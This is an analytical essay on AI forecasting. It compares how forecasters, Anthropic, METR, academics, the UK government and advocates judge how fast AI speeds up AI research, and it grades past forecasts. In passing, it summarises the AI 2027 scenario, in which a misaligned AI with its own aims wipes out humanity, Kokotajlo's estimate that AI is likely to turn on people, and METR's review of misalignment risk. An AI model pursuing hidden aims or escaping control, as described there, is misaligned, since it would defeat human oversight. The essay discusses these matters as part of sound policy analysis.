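With eight superforecasters and only four to six experts per question, the ranking of the questions is unreliable. No two individual interview questions had average scores that differed by a statistically significant amount. The experts found the question about aligned AI in 2070 most informative, but the superforecasters found it much less useful. On average, the superforecasters thought "no aligned AI" would make extinction slightly less likely, perhaps because they reasoned that a world without aligned AI would probably also lack very capable AI.

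*The promise of conditional forecasting* suggests that such disagreements may come from a deeper difference in how people divide up the world. Someone who thinks mainly about the competence of institutions could regard two questions about different crises as nearly the same, while someone who thinks about each crisis separately would want both answers. No single list of questions would suit both people equally well.

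A more basic problem is that the forecasters themselves judge how informative a question is, by predicting how an event would change their minds. Nobody can check those predictions until the events have had time to happen. Conditional forecasts are also difficult. Many forecasters' first answers implied that the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. People may also reinterpret an event once it happens, as forecasters in the institute's study of AI and epidemics had reason to do when a model passed the virology test so early. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again once the 2030 questions settle.

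The method is also laborious. It took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and many experts were willing to suggest questions but less keen to rate them. AI models could do part of the work. At a forecasting conference in 2023, people rated questions without knowing whether a person or a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 had written them. On average, the model's questions scored higher. The contest was very small, but today's models are far more capable.

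The Forecasting Research Institute already uses a less time-consuming approach in its LEAP surveys. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel first answers an open question, such as what AI's main cognitive limitations are. Staff then turn the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave. This brings in experts' ideas without interviewing each of them for an hour, though the most common concern isn't necessarily the most informative one.

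### Would the answer change a decision?

McCaslin and colleagues want forecasts to help policymakers. They argue that if the final outcome matters for policy, an earlier event matters in proportion to how likely it is and how strongly it is related to that outcome. This is often a sensible guide, but a question can be very informative without being *decision-relevant*. A question is decision-relevant only if some decision would change depending on the answer.

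In the example with a 5% risk, suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a government could prevent it with a precaution. The government should act if the precaution costs less than the expected loss. That loss is $5 billion now, but would rise to $15 billion if the event happens and fall to $2.5 billion if it doesn't.

| Cost of the precaution | Without the answer | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Value of knowing in advance |
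|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Act | Act | Act | Nothing |
| $10 billion | Don't act | Act | Don't act | $1 billion |
| $20 billion | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | Nothing |

If the precaution costs $10 billion, the answer has a 20% chance of leading the government to save $5 billion, so it is worth $1 billion on average. If the precaution costs much less or much more, the government would do the same thing whatever it learned. But the question has 10.3% of the maximum value of information (VOI) in all three cases.

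The answer also has to arrive before the decision. If the government must choose in 2027 and the question resolves in 2030, the government can use only a forecast, which may be well worth having but is worth less than the answer itself.

AI timelines matter for some decisions and not for others. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages AI governance and policy work at Coefficient Giving, told Epoch AI that timelines are a key crux for the grant-maker's AI strategy. For example, a funder considering a six-year programme to train new AI safety researchers, starting in 2027, might want them ready before AI can do 80% of eight-hour software tasks. The programme would end in 2033, so it matters whether the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert (2030) or median member of the public (2037) is right. It doesn't matter whether the experts or the superforecasters (2028) are right, because both dates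 fall before the programme ends. A company deciding whether to protect its models from theft would probably do so whichever date is right, so the forecasts are irrelevant to that decision.

This also explains why a question can be nearly useless for one purpose and important for another. The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study thought they would learn almost nothing about extinction from knowing whether AI would match human intelligence by 2040, but any of them could still have needed the answer to decide whether to fund the training programme.

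Some laws place duties on AI developers only if they train a model with more than a stated amount of computing power. Epoch AI gives these thresholds as an example of where it can help governments. It could estimate how many developers a threshold would cover in three years, and point out that the threshold would have to rise over time for the law to keep covering only a few. The estimate would probably be of little use for judging the risk of extinction, but a legislator might need it to write the law.

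The size of that rise follows from the growth in computing power. If developers' training compute grows fourfold a year, a company now using a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about 20 months. To keep covering the same companies and no others, a law would have to raise its threshold 64-fold over three years. A legislator who wants to regulate only the largest developers should therefore write automatic increases into the law, or base the threshold on something else, such as a company's spending. But a legislator who thinks any model above a certain size is dangerous would keep the threshold fixed however many developers crossed it, and would use their number only for decisions such as how many inspectors to hire.

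## How does their work differ from that of AI companies, academics, governments and advocates?

AI companies, universities, governments and campaigners also make claims about where AI is heading. In 2026 many of them took up the same question: how much is AI speeding up AI research? Their answers differ partly because they have different evidence and partly because they want an answer for different purposes. These are the typical differences, though every row has exceptions:

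| | Evidence | Main incentive | Output | Speed | Who corrects errors | Policy advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting organisations | Public data, surveys, occasional private access | A reputation for accuracy | Probabilities, data, scenarios | Days to months | Readers and events | Some groups |
| AI companies | Unreleased models, staff, spending | Sales, investment, freedom to operate | Risk reports, filings, posts | First to know, selective in publishing | Outsiders they let in | Yes |
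| Academics | Experiments, public data, history | Publication and originality | Papers, yearly reports | Months to years | Reviewers and later papers | Sometimes |
| Governments | Expert advice, public and confidential data | Advice that many departments can use | Scenarios, guidance | Months to years | Later editions | They make the policy |
| Advocates | Mostly public data | Changing decisions | Statements, campaigns | Days to weeks | Opponents | Yes, as their purpose |

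### What Anthropic can see

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. That is largely right. Epoch AI can tell from public test scores that models are improving faster, but not why. Outsiders also see a model only once it goes on sale. METR, by contrast, learned the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) considers this one of the most useful facts in the assessment, because a model that never goes on sale may still help build the next one.

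In September, Anthropic proposed three measures for tracking development inside AI companies: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate.

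If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The share alone doesn't show the real speed-up, which could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because Claude may be leading work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Its figure for the second quarter, with a slightly different baseline, was eight times. Research is unlikely to have become more than five times as fast in one quarter, so the amount of code is a poor guide to the pace of research. Staff in an informal poll estimated their own speed-up at twelvefold, while METR thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. All these figures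 could be correct because they measure different things, but a company could give very different impressions by choosing which one to publish.

Even Anthropic's own staff had no agreed view of how much AI had contributed to the speed-up. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

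It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would prefer a high or a low figure. A high figure may attract investors, and it supports chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. But a high figure also brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy and gives critics a reason to demand restrictions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to Cotra, the threshold in force since July 2026 is met only if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI's contribution must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

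Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this threshold among the rules that had changed since the previous report. The company therefore set the threshold, revised it and judged whether it had been met. It may have had good reasons for the revision, but a forecasting platform that changed a question's rules halfway through would normally have to start a new question.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the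 private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The wording matters because readers will take "not yet" to mean that the company is safely below the threshold, and "roughly two" to mean that nobody can be sure. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models posed little risk of catastrophe, but they disagreed about whether the company should have treated the threshold as reached.

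In a May review, METR (2026) had found a plainer mistake in Anthropic's previous report, from February, which counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. METR also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, which suggests that outside reviewers can correct a company's errors when the company gives them enough information.

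The company also sets the terms of such reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review for METR or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Still, a veto can influence what reviewers write, and readers cannot detect that. METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions of the larger November assessment, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence readers could see. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

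### From "may imminently" to "met"

A company preparing to sell shares to the public in the United States must file an S-1. The company can be liable for misleading investors, so its lawyers have a reason to mention risks that its marketing staff would leave out. At the start of November, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on "what we have observed from current models".

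The policy's rule applies even if Anthropic only expects to cross the threshold, but Cotra read the published evidence as showing that it already had. By relying on expectation, the company could accept that the rule applied without accepting that its August judgement had been wrong. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

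An earlier disagreement shows how much can depend on the conversion from staff productivity to overall progress, a step few readers would notice. After staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at around 5x, if productivity means how fast each researcher works, and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about 8x. Cotra later estimated 10x.

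A company at 4x is far from its threshold if it needs 40x, but almost there if it needs 5x. The outsiders have the better argument here. By Cotra's simple method from November, speeding up researchers 40-fold would make software progress 6.3 times as fast and overall progress about four times as fast, before allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic may have meant something looser by "productivity", but in that case its survey provides little evidence about the threshold either way.

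These are the main answers to the question of how much AI research has sped up:

| Who answered | What they could see | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August, in public | Everything inside the company | Significantly faster, not yet twofold |
| Anthropic, August, in private | The same | Just under twofold, plausibly more |
| METR, November | Internal data and interviews | Progress about twice as fast, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration |
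| AI Futures Project, November | METR's published assessment | A 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI |
| Epoch AI | Public test scores | Faster progress, cause unclear |

The forecasters have leanings of their own. The AI Futures Project became famous for a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research, so METR's result supported its best-known claim. Epoch AI's reputation depends on its data, which gives it a reason to avoid conclusions that go beyond them. Both groups publish their inputs, so readers can check their reasoning more easily than Anthropic's, but neither had the evidence that METR found most informative.

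AI companies also make forecasts about the more distant future. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic is the only AI company known to have an official date for AGI. In policy recommendations sent to the White House's science office in March 2025, it said it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, but gave no probability. Anthropic has since set up a research institute to study the economy, security and the automation of AI research (Anthropic, 2026). The institute will therefore ask many of the same questions as the independent groups. It will be much less independent than they are, but will have much better evidence because it can use information from inside the company.

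### Academics start from a different default

Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* is an annual collection of data on AI research, performance, investment and regulation. It overlaps with Epoch AI's databases, but it mainly records what has happened, and it comes out too rarely to follow a fast-moving question. For example, most of the evidence about the speed-up at Anthropic appeared after the 2026 edition.

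Academics and forecasters do overlapping work. Epoch AI lists a joint report with the AI Index on the cost of developing AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief scientist is a university psychologist, and its study of economists could have come from an economics department. The main difference is that forecasting groups are willing to publish a numerical estimate while the evidence is still poor, which most academics are trained to avoid.

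*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, differs from the forecasters' work in a more basic way. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society through the same slow process as other important technologies, such as electricity and the internet. First researchers invent a method, then companies build products with it, and then people and organisations reorganise their work around those products. Factories needed decades to gain much from electric motors, because the gains came only when owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

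A forecaster who extrapolates trends usually assumes that progress will continue and looks for reasons it might stop, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will resemble earlier technologies and look for reasons it might not. Someone who shares their assumption can accept that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast and still expect little change in hospitals or courts, because the faster improvement concerns only the first stage.

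Their argument is strongest for work where mistakes are dangerous and institutions change slowly, and weakest for AI research, because an AI company can adopt its own product the day it is ready. If Anthropic's ratings are roughly right, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in six months. This matters outside the company only if better AI can also shorten the later stages, and neither side has shown whether it can.

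In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with members of the AI Futures Project, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed, among other things, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Both groups could therefore want measurements from inside AI companies, the forecasters because they think an explosion is likely and the academics because the measurements would show whether they were wrong.

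### Governments prepare for several futures

The British government avoids choosing between these views by describing five possible futures, which departments can use to test their policies. The Government Office for Science published them in *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. It worked with the government's AI Security Institute and its technology department.

The scenarios fall into three groups. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", it continues until AI matches most people at most mental tasks. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks by 2030, while competition pushes safety aside. The groups therefore imply different answers to how much AI is speeding up AI research. The office deliberately doesn't choose between them, and estimating each scenario's likelihood was outside the project's scope.

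The method dates from 2023, when the office consulted more than 70 experts. It identified five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it, and took two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts discarded the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the evidence and split job losses from adoption, which made six uncertainties.

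Suppose a department is planning to retrain office workers. The scheme might succeed in "Augmented Growth", where companies create many new roles, and fail in "Transformation Economy", where people lose their part in most tasks. The department can then look for a design that would help in both, whereas a single forecast might have led it to plan for only one. But if the better design costs twice as much, the department needs some idea of how likely "Transformation Economy" is, and the scenarios don't include that. The experts chose the five scenarios for variety, so the fact that two involve a slowdown doesn't mean the chance of a slowdown is 40%.

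The office argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty this deep. The forecasters' disagreement gives this argument some support. The AI Futures Project's team thinks AI like that in "Take-Off" could well arrive before 2028, while LEAP's experts thought AGI unlikely even by 2039. An official figure between the two would hide that disagreement. But a range would still be more useful than no estimate, because even the lower estimates are too high for a department to treat rapid progress as a remote possibility.

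The document also contains predictions, although the office insists that scenarios are not predictions. Its key findings include that AI's capabilities will continue to increase and that a few companies are likely to keep dominating the market. Anthropic was a little bolder when it described three possible futures in June. According to The Decoder, it considered a stall in progress unlikely because no trend had yet flattened.

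Governments' caution also makes them slower to publish. The office developed its first scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025. The second set came out in June 2026 and illustrates AI's progress with METR's 12-hour time horizon from February, although METR had by then published a figure of at least 16 hours. The delay hardly affects scenarios meant to last until 2030, but it would be a serious problem for a department that wanted to know how fast AI was advancing that summer.

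### Advocates want a verdict

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's main accusation is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark signed the statement, as did some people who want AI to develop faster. The center counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

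The accusation barely depends on the numbers that METR and the forecasters argue about. If it is hypocritical to race towards something while warning against it, it is hypocritical whether the pace is 1.3 times the old one or three times. The statement is therefore quick to write and easy for people with very different views to sign. Future measurements are also unlikely to prove it wrong, since nobody has defined how safe a company must be to count as safe. The signatures show that many informed people distrust Anthropic, but a government deciding whom to regulate would need to know whether Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors, and the signatures don't show that.

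Epoch AI does not lobby, recommend policies or take a position on whether AI progress is good, a question on which its staff disagree. If it estimated how much computing power Anthropic has, for example, both the company's critics and its defenders could use the figure. This neutrality probably helps it work with people on all sides, including AI companies and governments, some of which pay it.

A group's work can favour some outcomes over others even if the group refuses to give advice. Epoch AI accepts that some of its projects may help companies to build better AI, including its research on how models improve with scale and its mathematics benchmark made with OpenAI. Its choice of what to measure also matters, because people who see a new chart of rising capabilities every month may come to care more about capabilities than about, say, fraud. Still, a reader who distrusts Epoch AI's priorities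 can use its data without accepting them, whereas it is much harder to use a verdict without accepting the priorities behind it.

### Plan A: a recommendation in the form of a scenario

The AI Futures Project both forecasts and advocates. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". It begins in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, with superintelligence on course to arrive in 2030. The United States and China then agree to delay it until 2040.

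Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the rules of the exercise in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The team assumes that America makes only good decisions. Everyone else has to behave believably, and China may cheat whenever that would help it. The main events are:

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect |
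| Early 2030s | Companies build more capable AI under a shared limit, which both countries raise at the same rate |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at the level of top human experts, and AI systems work on making more powerful AI safe |
| About 2040 | If people are confident that the AI is safe, they let it guard such things as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

The agreement doesn't require trust, because only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. China might secretly use the remaining 1.5% to train a dangerous AI, but the team calculates that gaining a decisive advantage this way would take more than a decade. The equipment for monitoring data centres doesn't exist yet, though the team thinks it could be ready in one or two years.

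That hidden 1.5% is one reason the plan doesn't delay superintelligence indefinitely. Treaties also tend to collapse, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train dangerous AI on a small, easily hidden computer. If the agreement failed, the world would by then have perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power, so a new race would go much faster than the one the agreement had stopped. Kokotajlo therefore proposes that the two countries destroy the data centres they built under the agreement if it breaks down (interview summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

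The plan is also meant to stop AI research from speeding itself up in secret. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, while customers' conversations would stay private. This would reveal most of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Anthropic worries that the details would help its rivals catch up, whereas Kokotajlo wants rivals to catch up so that no company controls the most powerful AI alone. As a smaller measure, he suggests making companies use 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research.

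Even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario grows fast. Output rises by about 85% in a year in the early 2030s, and countries later limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a "citizen's dividend" provides most people's income. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected 3.5% growth in 2050 even with rapid progress, so anyone who accepts their forecasts will find this part of the plan the least believable.

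### Why the team wrote a story

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story, whereas a normal policy paper would list the inspections and limits and explain why each is a good idea. It wanted to work through events step by step and avoid abstractions such as "doom" and "utopia". To write the story, it had to consider what happens next, including who loses their job once AI reaches expert level and what China does when it suspects a hidden data centre. More than a dozen supplements cover the technical details. Alexander adds that the plan is meant as a "floor", so when a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, voters can ask where it leads and whether the result would be better than Plan A.

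The scenario form has a weakness in politics, where this plan depends heavily on the assumption that American leaders will decide wisely. A reader of the announcement objected that the plan has those leaders adopt the AI safety community's view of a race with China by about 2028, and that it leaves out an obvious alternative, in which the government takes over the AI companies. If both presidential candidates were looking for dramatic answers to an unpopular industry, as the scenario describes, nationalisation might appeal more than a complicated treaty. This is a serious gap in a document that tries to work out who would do what, though adding a branch to the story could fill it.

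### Should one group do both?

The best argument for making both forecasts and recommendations is that a recommendation already contains forecasts. Anyone who proposes a treaty is predicting that the other side might sign it and that it would reduce the danger. The AI Futures team at least gives numbers, putting the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with such a plan. Under current conditions, he thinks it more likely than not that AI would turn on people.

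If the risk without the plan is roughly 50%, each percentage point added to the plan's chance of happening would reduce the overall risk by 0.35 points. Raising that chance from 5% to 20% would cut the risk from about 48% to 43%. It would be strange for people who believed these numbers to refuse to recommend anything in order to seem neutral. Most advocates never state their assumptions clearly enough for anyone to do this calculation.

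The same people wrote the plan and estimated the risk with and without it. Even if they are completely honest, a year spent on a proposal gives them a reason to see the alternatives as worse. There is also no rule to settle whether "something like it" has happened, so the 5% to 20% estimate falls short of the standard that forecasters usually set themselves. If the United States rejects the plan and disaster doesn't follow, they can attribute that to luck, and if it adopts the plan and disaster follows anyway, they can say that the country made a mistake that the scenario had ruled out.

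In December 2025, when it was already working on Plan A, the team pushed back its forecast for full coding automation by three to five years, which made its warnings sound less urgent. This is some evidence that the team doesn't choose dates to suit its advocacy. But advocacy could still bias the forecasts in subtler ways, such as by affecting which objections the team takes seriously, and the team has since moved its dates earlier again.

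Confusion among readers may be the bigger problem. Many people took AI 2027 as a firm prediction for 2027, although its authors' median forecasts were mostly later. A second scenario from the same team, with 2040 in its title, could lead people to think the team has pushed its forecast back by thirteen years.

But a group that does both can notice when its plan has gone out of date. In the interview, recorded in late July, the American president decides whether to pursue Plan A in 2028 or 2029. By November, everyone on the team thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the research that the treaty was meant to slow will be largely automated before the president begins negotiating. Kokotajlo had already come to favour regulating domestically first and inviting China to do the same later, and the newer forecasts strengthen the case for that order.

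Other forecasters could check much of the plan without endorsing it. LEAP's panel could estimate how likely China would be to accept inspections if the United States proposed them, or how many chips inspectors would miss. The panellists did not spend a year writing the proposal and would lose nothing if it turned out to be a bad one.

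## How accurate have the forecasts been?

The most important AI forecasts are about future years, so nobody can check them yet. But forecasters have also answered many short-range questions since 2022, and enough of these have resolved to show where forecasters tend to go wrong. They have mostly underestimated AI's test scores and AI companies' revenues, and overestimated public concern about AI.

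### Three years ahead: the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides the longest check so far. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and they made their final forecasts in October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled, on subjects from AI tests to carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

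| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The results surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more. A single event with a 2.3% chance proves little, but four surprises in the same direction are harder to dismiss. The four results are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models raised them all. Any one of them alone favours the experts over the superforecasters by two to four to one. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the ratios between the two columns. The true strength of the evidence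 lies between these figures.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

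Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters did not beat two rules that need no judgement: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. Even the median forecast did not beat extending the trend. These rules did well because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

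The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their long-term risk estimates, so the record doesn't favour either the worried or the unworried. The accuracy score may also be the wrong test, because it mixes questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices. Even correctly predicting that AI would soon win mathematics medals doesn't show skill at predicting whether it would kill people. Still, the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk do seem to deserve somewhat less trust, because they rested partly on a belief that AGI was far off, and AI has since improved faster than the superforecasters expected.

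### One year ahead: AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey covered a shorter period, and its respondents expected a lot of AI. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, most of whom heard about it through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If enthusiasm for AI makes people overestimate it, this group should have overestimated it.

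| Question | Value when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
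| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating | Low | 60% chance | Yes, to medium |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks | Medium | 30% chance | Yes, to high |
| OpenAI raises its rating for AI acting autonomously | Low | 65% chance | Yes, to medium |
| OpenAI raises its rating for persuasion | Medium | 40% chance | Void: OpenAI dropped the category |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
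| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but only because two errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and around 10% too high among those who answered after it.

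Among the benchmarks, forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Some expected companies to avoid reporting a high score because it would attract unwelcome attention, and some made the same argument about OpenAI's risk ratings, but the companies published the results anyway. On biological and chemical weapons, forecasters also underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training.

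Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 86% of the ranges for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld contained it, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Forecasters were therefore overconfident about revenue but not, on the whole, about benchmark scores. This is weak evidence because each question has only one result, and a single surprising result can make the whole group look overconfident.

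Part of the error in the revenue forecast came from the survey's outdated starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure and removed about two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

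Some professional forecasters did well. Cotra came third, and according to the AI Futures Project, its staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Their colleague Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he had chosen the scoring method and decided how each question settled. This was sensible, but he was still judging a contest that his colleagues had entered.

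### How closely has the world followed AI 2027?

AI 2027 describes how events would unfold, whereas survey answers are single numbers. The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, companies sell impressive but unreliable AI agents as personal assistants. By late 2025, OpenBrain has trained Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research. Coding automation follows in early 2026, and in mid-2026 China's government starts to bring its AI companies together to catch up. AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and then takes over the research, reaching superintelligence around the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and an AI with its own aims eventually wipes out humanity, while in the other, OpenBrain slows down in time to keep its AI under control.

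To grade AI 2027, its authors measure the *pace of progress*. They compare how long the scenario takes to reach the real world's current level with how long the real world took. For example, the leading company in the scenario is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario came out. OpenAI, which was worth $300 billion at the start, reached $500 billion in October, after about six months. On that measure, the world moved at roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

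The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was especially slow, with the best model scoring 74.5% by mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion. Most of the team had considered the scenario faster than their median forecasts, so they should have expected a pace somewhat below 100%.

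The team also uses the pace to forecast the real takeoff. In the story, the takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the real takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Among the qualitative predictions, they thought the early-2026 section on coding automation had held up very well, but the mid-2026 section had done worse because China had apparently not consolidated its AI projects. The least accurate numerical prediction was again the one for public concern about AI, which made them wonder whether they should have picked a different measure. A better measure may well exist, but predictions lose much of their value if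 the forecaster replaces the ones that fail.

### The trouble with marking your own work

Some of the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% may come from a change in which predictions were graded. For the second grading, the team removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, which were by then out of date. One of the removed predictions was for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been furthest behind the forecast. Removing expired predictions is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but an assessment of AI 2027's accuracy should still include them.

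The way the team averages the results matters even more. The first grading covered 15 predictions, of which seven were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The team first averaged within each category, so that computing power counted only once, and got a pace of 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By the team's own simple method, the choice has a large effect on the forecast:

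| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest result by category) | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% (the headline) | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 84% (median of single predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The team had a good reason for its choice, since seven predictions about chips shouldn't outweigh everything else. It also chose the method that made its scenario look less accurate. But it would have been better to fix the method in April 2025, before anyone knew how the choice would affect the result.

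Another problem is that the graph of time horizons the team originally published with the scenario contained an error. In August 2025 readers noticed that actual progress was falling behind the graph. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that its fastest line reached 4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of the year, while the new GPT-5 managed 25 minutes. Progress has run at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the published line, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a correct line from the same model.

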